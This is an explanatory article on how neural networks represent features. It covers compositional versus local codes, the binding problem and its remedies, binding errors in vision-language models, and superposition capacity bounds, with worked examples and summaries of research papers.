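Whether a code needs right angles depends on the training method. For example, a code might place the red circle at (0, 0), the green circle at (1, 0), the red square at (−2, 1) and the green square at (−1, 1). Colour and shape still add up, but the colour step (1, 0) and the shape step (−2, 1) aren't at right angles. After training on the first three objects, the widest-margin boundary for colour is the vertical line x = 0.5, which puts the green square on the red side. Least squares, which minimizes the squared errors, instead finds the formula x + 2y from any three of the four objects when red counts as 0 and green as 1. This formula gives 0 for both red objects and 1 for both green ones. Least squares also finds y for shape, so with this method the code meets all three requirements without right angles.

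According to an appendix to the paper, when a code is the sum of its parts but the parts aren't at right angles to each other, correct readouts exist, but the assumed training won't necessarily produce them.

Without stability, a code doesn't even have to decompose into parts. Uselis and colleagues construct codes in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly, although sums of colour and shape parts explain as little as 32% of the variation between patterns. This is possible because each vector can move within the right region without changing its classification. They call stability an idealization, and it is a strong one. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing and the probabilities approach 0 and 1, so the proof has to compare rescaled boundaries instead of final probabilities.

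The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's title. It describes the code that a widest-margin learner needs to succeed in the same way from every permitted training set. Extending the same structure to four colours and four shapes is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

However a network is trained, a code for k attributes needs at least k dimensions, no matter how many values each attribute has. Each attribute needs a boundary, and with fewer than k dimensions the boundaries create too few regions to separate every combination of values. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued attributes have eight combinations.

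For the coloured shapes, two units with graded values are enough. One unit can encode the colour as 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other can encode the shape in the same way. If the colour unit has activity x, a readout can give colour j the score 2jx − j². This equals x² − (x − j)², so it is highest for the correct colour. The readout has to compare several scores because, if red is 1, green is 2 and blue is 3, a single threshold on x can't separate green from both red and blue.

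The minimum number of dimensions rises to 1 + k(n − 1) if the readout must give every correct value one fixed score and every wrong value another, where k is the number of attributes and n is the number of values per attribute. For the coloured shapes the minimum is seven, the same number of dimensions that the eight-unit code spans.

### What trained vision models have

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing models come to this structure. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images came from three collections that systematically vary four to seven attributes, such as an object's colour, shape, size and position.

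The part of a vector that belongs to one value, such as green, was estimated by averaging the vectors of all images with that value. The score is the share of the variation between images that the sums of these parts explain, so 1 would be perfect decomposition. A few dominant directions could otherwise inflate this score, so it was calculated using only the directions that the attribute readouts use, rescaled to equal variance. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42.

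In the models, directions for different attributes were closer to right angles than directions within the same attribute. Two directions are at right angles when their cosine is 0, and lie along the same line when it is 1 or −1. Ignoring sign, the cosine averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 between attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 within an attribute. In an encoder with random weights, the average between attributes was 0.32, so training seems to make the attributes more separate.

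Models with better decomposition also classified new combinations more accurately. In the main test, the readouts learned from 10% of the combinations and then classified ones they hadn't seen. Accuracy rose with the decomposition score in all three collections, though the trend flattened where accuracy was already nearly perfect.

This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The comparison is across models, so better training could improve both the decomposition and the accuracy without one causing the other. The decomposition score also uses the directions of the same readouts whose accuracy it is meant to predict, although the pattern held when the researchers used readouts derived from captions instead. The combinations were new to the readouts but may not have been new to the encoders, which had already trained on huge collections of images. The experiment therefore tests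 whether a readout transfers to new combinations, which is only part of handling an object the network has never seen.

### When compositional inputs still fail

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, start with a compositional code and work out what training on it produces. Their theory covers *kernel models*, in which the features are fixed and only a linear readout learns. Of all the readouts that fit the training data, training yields the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The theory requires that the similarity between two objects' patterns depend only on how many attribute values the objects share. In the eight-unit code, for example, a green square is equally similar to a green circle and a red square.

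They then pass this code through layers of units with random weights, which creates many conjunctive units and lets the readout fit any target on the training set. For a familiar object, the readout's output is the sum of a colour term, a shape term and a term for the combination. Training gives the readout no term for a new combination, so its output is only the colour term plus the shape term. Conjunctive units therefore don't help a readout compute the right answer for a new combination.

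This rules out some simple kinds of reasoning. Suppose six items form two hidden groups, and a network has to judge whether two items belong to the same group. If it learns that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. But a sum of one term per item can't express matching, for the same reason that no weights could select black circles and white triangles. Such a sum can express ordering, because each item only needs a rank of its own. If the network learns that A ranks above B and B above C, the sum can correctly rank A above C.

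With three or more attributes, combination terms can be useful if training included the relevant part of the combination. Suppose a cue determines whether the network should respond to colour or to shape. If training paired each colour and each shape with each cue, the network can in principle respond correctly to a new pairing of colour and shape.

The readout can get unseen objects wrong even when the target is a simple sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. For example, the same seven training objects could have new feature values: 0 for red and circle, 3 for green and square, −1 for blue and triangle, and −2 for black and cross. A green circle should then give 3. With conjunctive units available, the smallest weights come from splitting that 3 between the green feature and the green-circle combination. If conjunctive units make up a fifth of the representation, by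 the theory's measure, green gets 2 and the combination gets 1. Square also gets 2, for the same reason. The readout therefore gives 4 instead of 6 for the unseen green square, although it fits all seven training objects perfectly.

In general, the prediction for an unseen object is the correct answer multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here S is the share of the representation that belongs to each single attribute, and p is the number of values per attribute that training pairs with every value of the other attribute. The formula assumes that both attributes have the same set of numerical values, and that these average zero, both overall and among the p values. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 2/3. Without conjunctive units, S is 0.5 and m is 1. More training objects also bring m closer to 1. Extra random layers lower m because they increase the share of conjunctive units.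 With the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative input, the share of the full combination approaches 100% as layers are added, which turns a compositional code into something very like a local one.

This is consistent with the converse that Uselis and colleagues prove, which concerns recognizing attribute values from a code that decomposes exactly. Such a code can't contain conjunctive units. Recognition also tolerates larger errors than addition does, because a score that is a third too low can still be the highest.

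The other failure is *shortcut bias*, which can reverse the answers. In the task with the cue, suppose colours and shapes each fall into categories 1 and 2, and the correct answer is the category of the attribute the cue selects. Training leaves out every object whose colour is in category 2 and whose shape is in category 1. In the remaining data, the answer is 1 in two-thirds of cases when the cue selects colour, and 2 in two-thirds of cases when it selects shape. A model can rely on this correlation and memorize the exceptions. But for the objects left out, the correct answer is 2 for colour and 1 for shape, so the shortcut is always wrong. The kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld tested scored either 100% or 0% on new combinations, depending on how strongly their features represented the cue, the pairs and the full combination.

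Networks that also learn their own features failed in similar ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained several kinds of image networks on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. On the addition task, predictions for new pairs were too close to zero, as the theory predicts. They improved when the networks were trained on more combinations and when the two images were further apart. In the digit networks, the greater distance also made the internal code less conjunctive. On the hardest version of the cue task, the networks scored below chance. The theory predicts the direction of these errors in deep networks but not their size, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could avoid them.

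## What happens when several objects are present at once?

The compositional code handles a new green square well because it reuses the green unit and the square unit, but this reuse can make scenes with two objects ambiguous. Suppose a network represents a scene by *overlay*, so that a unit is on if any object in the scene would switch it on. A red square (1000 0100) with a green circle (0100 1000) gives 1100 1100, and so does a red circle with a green square. A later layer can detect that red, green, circle and square are all present, but not which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the *binding problem*.

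There are 120 possible pairs of different objects. In 48 of them, the two objects share a colour or a shape, and each of these pairs has a unique pattern. For example, only a red circle and a red square give 1000 1100. Each of the other 72 pairs has the same pattern as one other pair. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. If k objects have k different colours and k different shapes, there are k! ways to match the colours to the shapes, which is six for three objects and 24 for four. If the number of objects is also unknown, 1100 1100 fits seven combinations of red and green circles and squares: two pairs, four sets of three, and the set of all four.

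The local code gives the two scenes different patterns. The red square and green circle activate its second and fifth units, while the red circle and green square activate its first and sixth. Each of the 65,536 possible sets of objects has its own pattern, but two green squares produce the same pattern as one.

The dense code does worst with several objects. In the earlier example, the black cross had the pattern 1010 and the red triangle 0011. Together they give 1011, which is the green square's pattern. Since the 16 objects use all 16 patterns, every scene has the same pattern as some single object. Using units that add their inputs helps a little. The black cross and red triangle then give 1021, but so do the green square and the blue circle (1011 and 0010). Only 32 of the 120 possible pairs have a unique sum.

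An older name for this kind of ambiguity is the *superposition catastrophe*, which goes back to the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986. "Superposition" there means overlaying patterns, not storing more features than there are dimensions.

### What the remedies cost

A separate unit for every combination of features would remedy this, but that is effectively a local code, which loses the compositional code's advantage with unseen objects.

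A code with a unit for each pair of features needs far fewer units than a local code. Ten attributes with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so 4,500 units cover them all, compared with 10 billion for the local code. These units are enough to link the features of any two objects, but not always those of three. For example, a large red square, a large green circle and a small green square together switch on the units for "large and green", "large and square" and "green and square". Adding a large green square wouldn't change that pattern, so a later layer can't tell whether one is present.

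A conjunctive unit can also stand for several combinations. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (O'Reilly and Busby, 2001) calls such units *coarse-coded* and argues that the supposed explosion in the number of units comes from assuming one unit per combination. Its example has three colours and three shapes, with six feature units and one extra unit that fires for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. The two-object scenes in which the objects share no feature form nine pairs, and both scenes in a pair activate the same feature units. The extra unit distinguishes them because it fires for only one scene in each pair.

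Four colours and four shapes need two extra units, for a total of ten instead of 16. A unit that fired for both the red circle and the red square would be on for both of our original scenes, so it couldn't separate them. A useful unit can therefore cover at most one object of each colour and each shape, such as the red circle, green square, blue triangle and black cross. That unit can't separate a red triangle with a green cross from a red cross with a green triangle, because it stays off for both. A second unit for the red square, green triangle, blue cross and black circle separates these and all the remaining twins.

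But separating scenes is easier than reading objects from them. Suppose a linear readout has to detect green circles, and give the two extra units weights u and v. Twin scenes have the same features, so only the extra units can make a difference:

- A red square with a green circle switches on the second extra unit, and its twin without a green circle switches on the first. The readout needs v > u.
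- A blue triangle with a green circle switches on the first, and its twin switches on the second. The readout needs u > v.

No weights satisfy both. Three objects also overwhelm the ten-unit code, because six matchings are possible and two on-off units have only four patterns.

O'Reilly and Busby expect a realistic network to have many partly redundant units of this kind, and they trained a network to see whether it would learn them. Its input showed two objects on a four-by-four grid, each made of two out of eight features. The network had to answer which object was at a location, where an object was, or how the two were arranged. It had 200 *hidden units*, the units between input and output, for 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, it got roughly 95% of its answers right for familiar objects in new locations. For two objects that training had left out, which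 were new combinations of familiar features, the error rate levelled off at about 15%. Many hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location alone or to object features alone. O'Reilly and Busby don't think such units solve the whole problem and expect the brain to need selective attention as well.

Another approach, Smolensky's *tensor product*, builds the combinations by multiplication. Its units form a table, and the unit in row i and column j has activity cᵢ × sⱼ, where c is the colour's pattern and s is the shape's. If green is 0100 and square is also 0100, a green square turns on only the unit in the second row and second column. With patterns like these, the table is the same as the 16-unit local code. A later layer finds the colour of the square in a scene by reading the table's second column.

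The tensor product also works when colours and shapes have distributed patterns, and the resulting code no longer looks local. However, it doesn't save units if the readout has to be exact. Reading out any set of objects exactly requires 16 linearly independent products, which takes at least four units for colour and four for shape. Three units each allow only nine linearly independent products, so some objects interfere with others.

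Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations*, from the 1990s, compress the table to the length of a single feature pattern by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. With one unit per colour and per shape, this would leave four units, and the green square would share its unit with the red triangle, the blue circle and the black cross. Plate instead used long random patterns, whose products overlap only slightly. Looking up the square's colour then gives the green pattern plus noise, so the network has to find the closest stored colour pattern. When k objects are stored together in n units, the right colour scores about 1 and the wrong ones vary around 0 by roughly √(k/n), which is about 0.1 for ten objects in 1,000 units.

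The last group of remedies keeps the feature units and adds a tag that marks which features belong together. The tag can be the time of firing, with the red and square units firing together and the green and circle units firing at another moment. This needs no extra feature units, but each cycle has room for only a limited number of separate moments. The tag can also be position, with a copy of the eight feature units at each place in the image, so 16 positions take 128 units. Detecting a green square anywhere still requires combining green and square at each position, either with 16 copies of the same detector or by feeding each position's features to one detector in turn.

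| Remedy | Units for 4 colours × 4 shapes | Units for 10 attributes × 10 values | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit for every combination | 16 | 10 billion | No transfer to unseen objects |
| A unit for every pair of features | 16 | 4,500 | False objects when there are three or more attributes |
| Feature units plus coarse conjunctive units | 10 for scenes of two objects | Depends on the number of objects | Some objects not linearly readable |
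| Compressed product of length n | n | n | Noise of about √(k/n) |
| Feature units at each of 16 positions | 128 | 1,600 | Repeated detectors |
| One object at a time | 8 | 100 | Time |

### Networks that had to hold several words

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to keep several words active at once. The network learned highly selective units, many of which responded to only one letter or word. They suggested that short-term memory may be why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

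That idea conflicted with a common view that the cortex needs overlapping, distributed patterns to generalize. The 2014 network hadn't been trained in a way that could test this, so the same group ran a second study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015). It used 1,000 artificial words, each with one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants. The network had 30 input units, one for each of these letters, 200 hidden units and 30 output units. It received a list of up to nine words and had to reproduce them in order. Training continued until it recalled half of all six-word lists correctly, which took 3 million trials with a vocabulary of 30 words and 15 million with 300. For comparison, networks of the same design learned the same vocabularies one word at a time.

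The researchers scored a hidden unit's selectivity for a letter as its weakest response to any word with the letter minus its strongest response to any word without it. A perfect letter detector scores 1.

| Training | Recall of new words | Hidden units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | Almost none | 0 |
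| 300 words, in lists | Close to recall of familiar words | 14 |

Networks trained on single words generalized with distributed codes. A network trained on 30 words one at a time did quite well on new words, but the network that learned the same 30 words in lists failed on them. Only the network trained on lists made from 300 words developed letter detectors, and it could recall lists of new words. Five repetitions gave the same pattern, with an average of 12.4 letter detectors.

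Making learning harder doesn't seem to be enough to produce the detectors. When the researchers cut the hidden layer to ten units and trained it on single words, learning took 10 million trials and no unit reached a selectivity of 0.5. With the threshold for counting a unit as a detector lowered to 0.1, removing one detector made the network fail to recall, on average, 25% of the words containing its letter and almost none of the others. The failure rate for words with the letter ranged from zero to 100%, so the network must have stored many letters in other units too.

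Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut made the case for distributed codes in this task, and their 2006 model of list recall was the starting point for these networks. According to Bowers and colleagues, Botvinick and Plaut accepted that overlaid patterns are ambiguous but argued that a network can learn which lists are likely and pick the most plausible reading. This works for familiar items. Their model recalled lists of letters, and Bowers and colleagues found no unit in it with selectivity above 0.5. But the bias towards likely lists also pushes a new word towards a familiar one, which would explain why the 30-word network failed. In 2009 Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 syllables and could recall lists containing the missing one. When Bowers and colleagues retrained that network, they found 18 detectors in it.

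The detectors in the 2015 study are local for letters, which are features of words, so the network learned something like the eight-unit compositional code for coloured shapes rather than the 16-unit local one. That makes its success with new words less surprising. But letter detectors alone can't distinguish the list "hat", "men" from the list "hen", "mat", because both contain the same opening consonants, vowels and final consonants. Something else in the hidden layer must have marked which letters belonged together. The recordings couldn't show what it was because they used one word at a time.

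The networks that generalized also received their input with one unit per letter. One network that failed on new letters received each letter as a random pattern, so a new letter had no familiar parts for the network to reuse. The main evidence for the claim that generalizing in this task requires localist units is therefore the comparison between 30 and 300 words. Bowers and colleagues don't extend this claim to every design. They describe other models of list recall that use distributed codes successfully because they store the list in connection weights and activate one item at a time.

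### Do vision-language models mix up features?

When people have no time to look at objects one by one, they sometimes make binding errors, such as reporting a red square when shown a green square and a red circle. In 2021 Steven Frankland and colleagues proposed that these limits result from compositional codes. Sharing feature units between objects lets people generalize, but objects represented by the same units at the same time interfere with each other, so people have to process them in turn. On this account, the more flexibly a system generalizes, the less it can process in parallel.

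In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) used this account to explain failures of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to detect whether a target was present among other shapes. When the target was the only green object, accuracy was perfect for any number of shapes. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number rose towards 50.

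In a second task, the models had to describe every object in an image. The researchers counted *feature triplets*, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors in images with more triplets. Splitting an image into parts helped GPT-4v in a task with three pairs of objects, where it described all the features correctly in 85% of cases from a single image and in 100% when each pair had its own image.

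Campbell and colleagues infer that the models must have compositional codes, since separate codes for each combination wouldn't interfere. Interference alone doesn't quite establish this, because overlaid dense patterns interfere too. But dense codes don't explain why shared features should predict the errors, so the result with triplets does favour a compositional code. Their counting experiment is weaker evidence. Accuracy dropped beyond about five objects and was lowest when all the objects were identical. But if every object is a green square, no colour can be paired with the wrong shape. The models must instead have trouble keeping copies of the same thing apart, which the on-off local code can't do either.

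The companies behind those four models don't allow access to their internal activity, so Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it single letters in four colours and four shapes, placed each of the 16 objects at 81 positions, and averaged the model's vectors for each object. They then compared the similarities between these averaged vectors with two templates: a compositional one, in which objects that share one feature are moderately similar, and a conjunctive one, in which each object resembles only itself. The model's similarities correlated with the compositional template at 0.93 and with the conjunctive one at 0.63. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B.

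The score of 0.63 doesn't show that Qwen's code is also partly conjunctive. A purely compositional code would get the same score, because the two templates correlate at 0.63 if one shared feature counts as a similarity of 0.5. A greater limitation is that each image contained only one object, so the result describes how the model represents a single object but not how it keeps several apart.

### Where the missing information is

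*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a network keeps objects apart. It defines *binding information* as the number of bits a representation supplies about which objects are present. A second version counts only the bits that the list of features doesn't already supply. Suppose two scenes are equally likely, one with a red square and a green circle, the other with a red circle and a green square. Both contain the same four features, so knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty. The local code supplies this bit, and the eight-unit code supplies none of it.

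The measure was applied to DINOv2-Large, one of the DINO models. Each test image contained 18 of 64 possible objects, which combined eight colours with eight shapes, and identifying the set took 39.9 bits. The model cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. The best readout recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary vector and 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch vectors. Most of the information is therefore in the patch vectors, which resemble the remedy of keeping feature units at each position, but over half of the information is missing from the summary vector.

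A linear readout of the summary vector recovered less than 1% of the information about binding that the features alone left undetermined, while a readout that could multiply pairs of units recovered 38%. Much of this was still recoverable when the readout for each object had to combine one part for its colour with one part for its shape, as in a tensor product. The summary vector therefore contains more than a list of features, but the next linear unit can use almost none of the information about binding. Huang and colleagues point out that a trained readout may find information that the model never uses.

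In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found evidence that models use position as a tag. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of several objects and a caption that described all but one, and the model had to complete the caption by describing the remaining object. In the middle layers, the model's internal state at the end of the caption mainly reflected that object's position. In later layers, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to work out the position first and then use it to look up the features.

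To test this, the researchers interfered with *attention*, the operation that lets a model draw information from selected parts of its input. Each image patch has a vector called a key, which helps determine how much the model draws on that patch. They used the average difference between the keys at two positions to swap the position signals of two objects, leaving the image unchanged. When they asked for the colour of one shape, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model retrieve the other shape's colour. It was far less effective in earlier layers. Language models similarly link a thing to its attribute by adding the same tag to the words for both.

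These tags become less reliable when objects share features. In a four-by-four grid of all 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, the model completed the caption correctly in 59% of cases. With more varied colours and shapes, its accuracy was 79%. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the position signal in the grid scenes with an average signal from the more varied scenes, accuracy rose to 70%, so weak position signals account for about half of the gap. It isn't clear why shared features weaken these signals, or what causes the other half.

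### Pointing, and newer models

If objects interfere because a model handles them together, handling them in turn should help without any change to the code. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to first list each object's coordinates, colour and shape. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly, but only the version that listed the objects first still succeeded when the image contained several copies of the target, which should have made the task easier. Both versions were also trained to count on images with up to ten objects. On images with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell as low as 0%, while the listing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned regularities of the training images instead of how to search or count.

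Haputhanthri and colleagues found that coordinates mattered more than the extra text. The best format they compared put each object's coordinates immediately before its description. Pointing also outperformed direct answers in Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5. On photographs the improvement was smaller, and both versions of Qwen had difficulty even with the numbers of objects they had been trained on.

Binding errors therefore persisted from the leading models of 2024 to the open models in the 2026 study. The open models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. None of these experiments tested the largest models of 2026, so how often those models still make such errors is unknown. Results already varied widely in 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes in describing the features of three pairs of objects, but it still had trouble finding a target among many objects. Models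 that reason in writing before they answer may do better, since they can describe objects one at a time. But writing alone probably won't be enough, because the models in the 2024 search and counting experiments already had instructions to describe each object before answering.

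## How many features can share the same units?

The number of features a group of units can represent depends on how many of those features are active at the same time. Olah treats the available patterns as a volume that a code can divide in different ways. So m on-off units can represent only m features that combine freely, but 2ᵐ items that never occur together.

Most real features lie between these extremes, because they can combine with many others but are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with only a modest public presence. A language model can store information about such a person even if the name makes up less than a millionth of its training text.

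Suppose a code has to store 1,000 features, of which at most three are active at once. These features can form 166,667,501 different sets, counting the empty one, and 28 on-off units have enough patterns to represent them all. Ten units would be enough if no two features occurred together, while 1,000 would be needed if every combination could occur. If the limit stays at three, every three extra units make room for about twice as many features, so capacity grows exponentially with the number of units.

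Capacity grows much more slowly if each feature has a fixed chance of being active, because adding features then also raises the number active at once. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of features is then only proportional to the number of units. An independent feature active 1% of the time carries about 0.081 bits, so at most about 12 such features can fit per on-off unit. At 0.1%, the limit is about 88.

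Counting the possible activity patterns sets no firm limit on how many features can share units with graded activity. A single unit could store 20 on-off features as the binary digits of one number if later units could distinguish about a million levels of its activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore compares codes by how well a given kind of decoder can recover the features.

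### A network that learned to overlap features

Interpretability researchers had suspected that trained networks use superposition, because many units respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues built a small network in which they could watch superposition develop. Much later work builds on this network.

Its input is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the features through a layer of only m units and then restore them:

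h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose column Wᵢ is feature i's direction in the m-dimensional space. The layer's activity h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To compute the estimate x′ᵢ, the model takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the *bias*), and uses ReLU to replace negative results with zero. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and examples, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

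In one experiment, a network had to pass five features of varying importance through two units. When all five were always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two *antipodal pairs*, each made of two features with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had units, however often the features were zero.

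The ReLU matters because it changes what an overlap costs. Without it, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second rises with every overlap between two directions, whether positive or negative, and this increase always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature once the dimensions run out. With a ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative outputs to zero. A negative bias can remove small positive overlaps too, though it also weakens the active feature's output. These effects matter more when features are sparser, because a larger share of non-empty inputs then have just one active feature.

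Overlap also let small changes to many inactive features add up in the readout of an important one. These networks' vulnerability to changes deliberately chosen to do this more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Two features in one unit

In the smallest case, two features share one unit with graded activity. Green adds 1 to the unit's activity h and red subtracts 1, so h = g − r, where g and r are 1 if the colour is present and 0 otherwise. This works for one coloured shape at a time, since no shape is both green and red. If a scene with several shapes contains both colours, they cancel to give h = 0, the same as if neither were present.

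Suppose each colour is present independently with probability p, so the variance of g is p(1 − p). We can score a decoder by the share of this variance it explains, R² = 1 − MSE / (p(1 − p)), where MSE is the decoder's mean squared error.

A decoder with a threshold at zero can use ReLU(h) for green and ReLU(−h) for red. It is right when neither colour is present and when only one is. When both are present, which happens with probability p², it misses both. The mean squared error for each colour is therefore p², and

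R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 1%, and it approaches 100% as the colours become rarer.

A purely linear decoder has no threshold and must estimate green as a + ch, for some constants a and c. The best c is the covariance of g and h divided by the variance of h, which is p(1 − p)/(2p(1 − p)) = ½, and the best a is p. The error that remains is

g − p − (g − r)/2 = (g + r)/2 − p

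Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of g, so R² is 50% for every p. Making the colours rarer doesn't help, because red alone lowers the estimate of green by 1/2, and red remains as common as green.

The same example shows when overlapping features is better than dropping one. If the unit stores only green and the decoder always reports red as absent, the expected error is p. Storing both gives an expected error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below ½. If the decoder instead makes the best possible guess at the missing values, overlapping has the smaller error for every p except ½, where the errors are equal.

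Suppose there are no such guesses, and errors about red count I times as much as errors about green, where I is at most 1. Dropping red gives an expected weighted error of Ip, and overlapping gives (1 + I)p², so overlapping is better when p < I/(1 + I). If red is a tenth as important as green, p must be below 1/11. Less important features must be rarer to be worth storing.

Elhage and colleagues found this kind of boundary by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The best solution jumped directly from dropping a feature to overlapping it with others, which they called a *phase change*.

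### What later work corrected

The original map of these phases left out a solution in which both features point in the same direction. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one unit exactly, for a network without biases. This solution is best when both features are important and often active. Both weights are then about 0.71, and the network outputs the average of the two features for each. If both are always active, the expected error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature or giving them opposite directions. Redwood Research reproduced the map but found that it looked quite different with other activation functions.

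Sparsity is only part of the condition for features to share dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in a related model with a quadratic loss, sharing depends on the *kurtosis* of a feature's values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values, after subtracting their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Features can share dimensions in the best solution only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is active less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%.

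A linear decoder can make less error if it doesn't have to read each feature along that feature's own direction. In the pentagon, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, reading each along its own direction gives an expected squared error of 7.5, summed over all five. The best reading directions reduce this to 3, which is the minimum for a linear decoder because two units can preserve only two of the five dimensions in which the features vary.

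The pentagons are a less general finding. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model, and later models with other losses or correlated features produced large shared blocks, clusters and cycles instead. Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that the random weights at the start of training can alone cause units to respond to several features, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Mixed responses alone are therefore poor evidence that a network has more features than dimensions.

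### How many units each decoder needs

The decoder matters just as much with more features. Three colours can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, with green at (1, 0), red at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87).

- If only green is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct 1, 0 and 0. Weighted sums alone can't do this for all three colours.
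- If green and red are both present, the ReLU gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right colours at half strength. A decoder that searches for the non-negative values with the smallest total that would produce this activity finds the correct 1, 1 and 0.
- If all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), just as in an empty scene. No decoder can tell these two cases apart.

Let n be the number of features, m the number of units and k the largest number of features active at once. Every feature has a direction and a value between −1 and 1. A decoder succeeds if its error for every feature stays below ε, whichever features are active and whatever their values.

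The simplest decoder is a single linear map, which reads each feature with a fixed weighted sum and no threshold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of units this decoder needs grows almost as fast as k², where k is the number of features active at once. The square comes from limiting the interference between features. If each readout picks up at most δ from any other feature, k active features can add up to an error of kδ, so keeping the error below ε requires δ to be below ε/k. With m units, two random directions overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to be about k²/ε². Keeping all pairs of n features below the limit adds a factor of log n, so a number of units proportional to k² log n/ε² is enough.

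Suppose a network must represent a million on-off features, with at most ten active at once. If each feature is assigned a random direction, a standard estimate is that the network needs about 22,000 units to keep the error in reading each feature below ½. Only 178 on-off units are needed to give every possible set of active features its own pattern, but a linear map generally couldn't read the features from those patterns.

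Carefully chosen directions might do better than random ones, especially since a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another. For example, if green is stored along (1, 0) and square along (0.6, 0.8), the two overlap, but the weights (1, −0.75) read green without interference from square, and (0, 1.25) read square without interference from green. Garg and colleagues rule out a large improvement of this kind by considering a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to detect its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that, if m is too small, such a table has a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for every large subset of the features, so the table has many large off-diagonal entries, and some readout responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these errors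 have the same sign, and activating those k features together pushes that readout's total error past ε.

The resulting lower limit is proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k). It holds when ε is fixed and below ½, n is large, and k is between 2 and some multiple of log n.

A decoder can use far fewer units if it searches for the active features. *Compressed sensing* is the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. A standard method, *basis pursuit*, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activity. If the directions are suitable, it exactly recovers every list with up to k active features from a number of units proportional to k log(n/k). Directions are suitable, roughly, if sums of a few of them keep their lengths and so can't cancel as the three colours did.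 Random directions usually meet this condition.

| Decoder | Units needed, up to a constant factor | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | At least (k²/log k) log(n/k); k² log n is enough | Error below a fixed ε for every input |
| Linear map with a threshold for each feature | Also at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) | On-off features, every input classified correctly |
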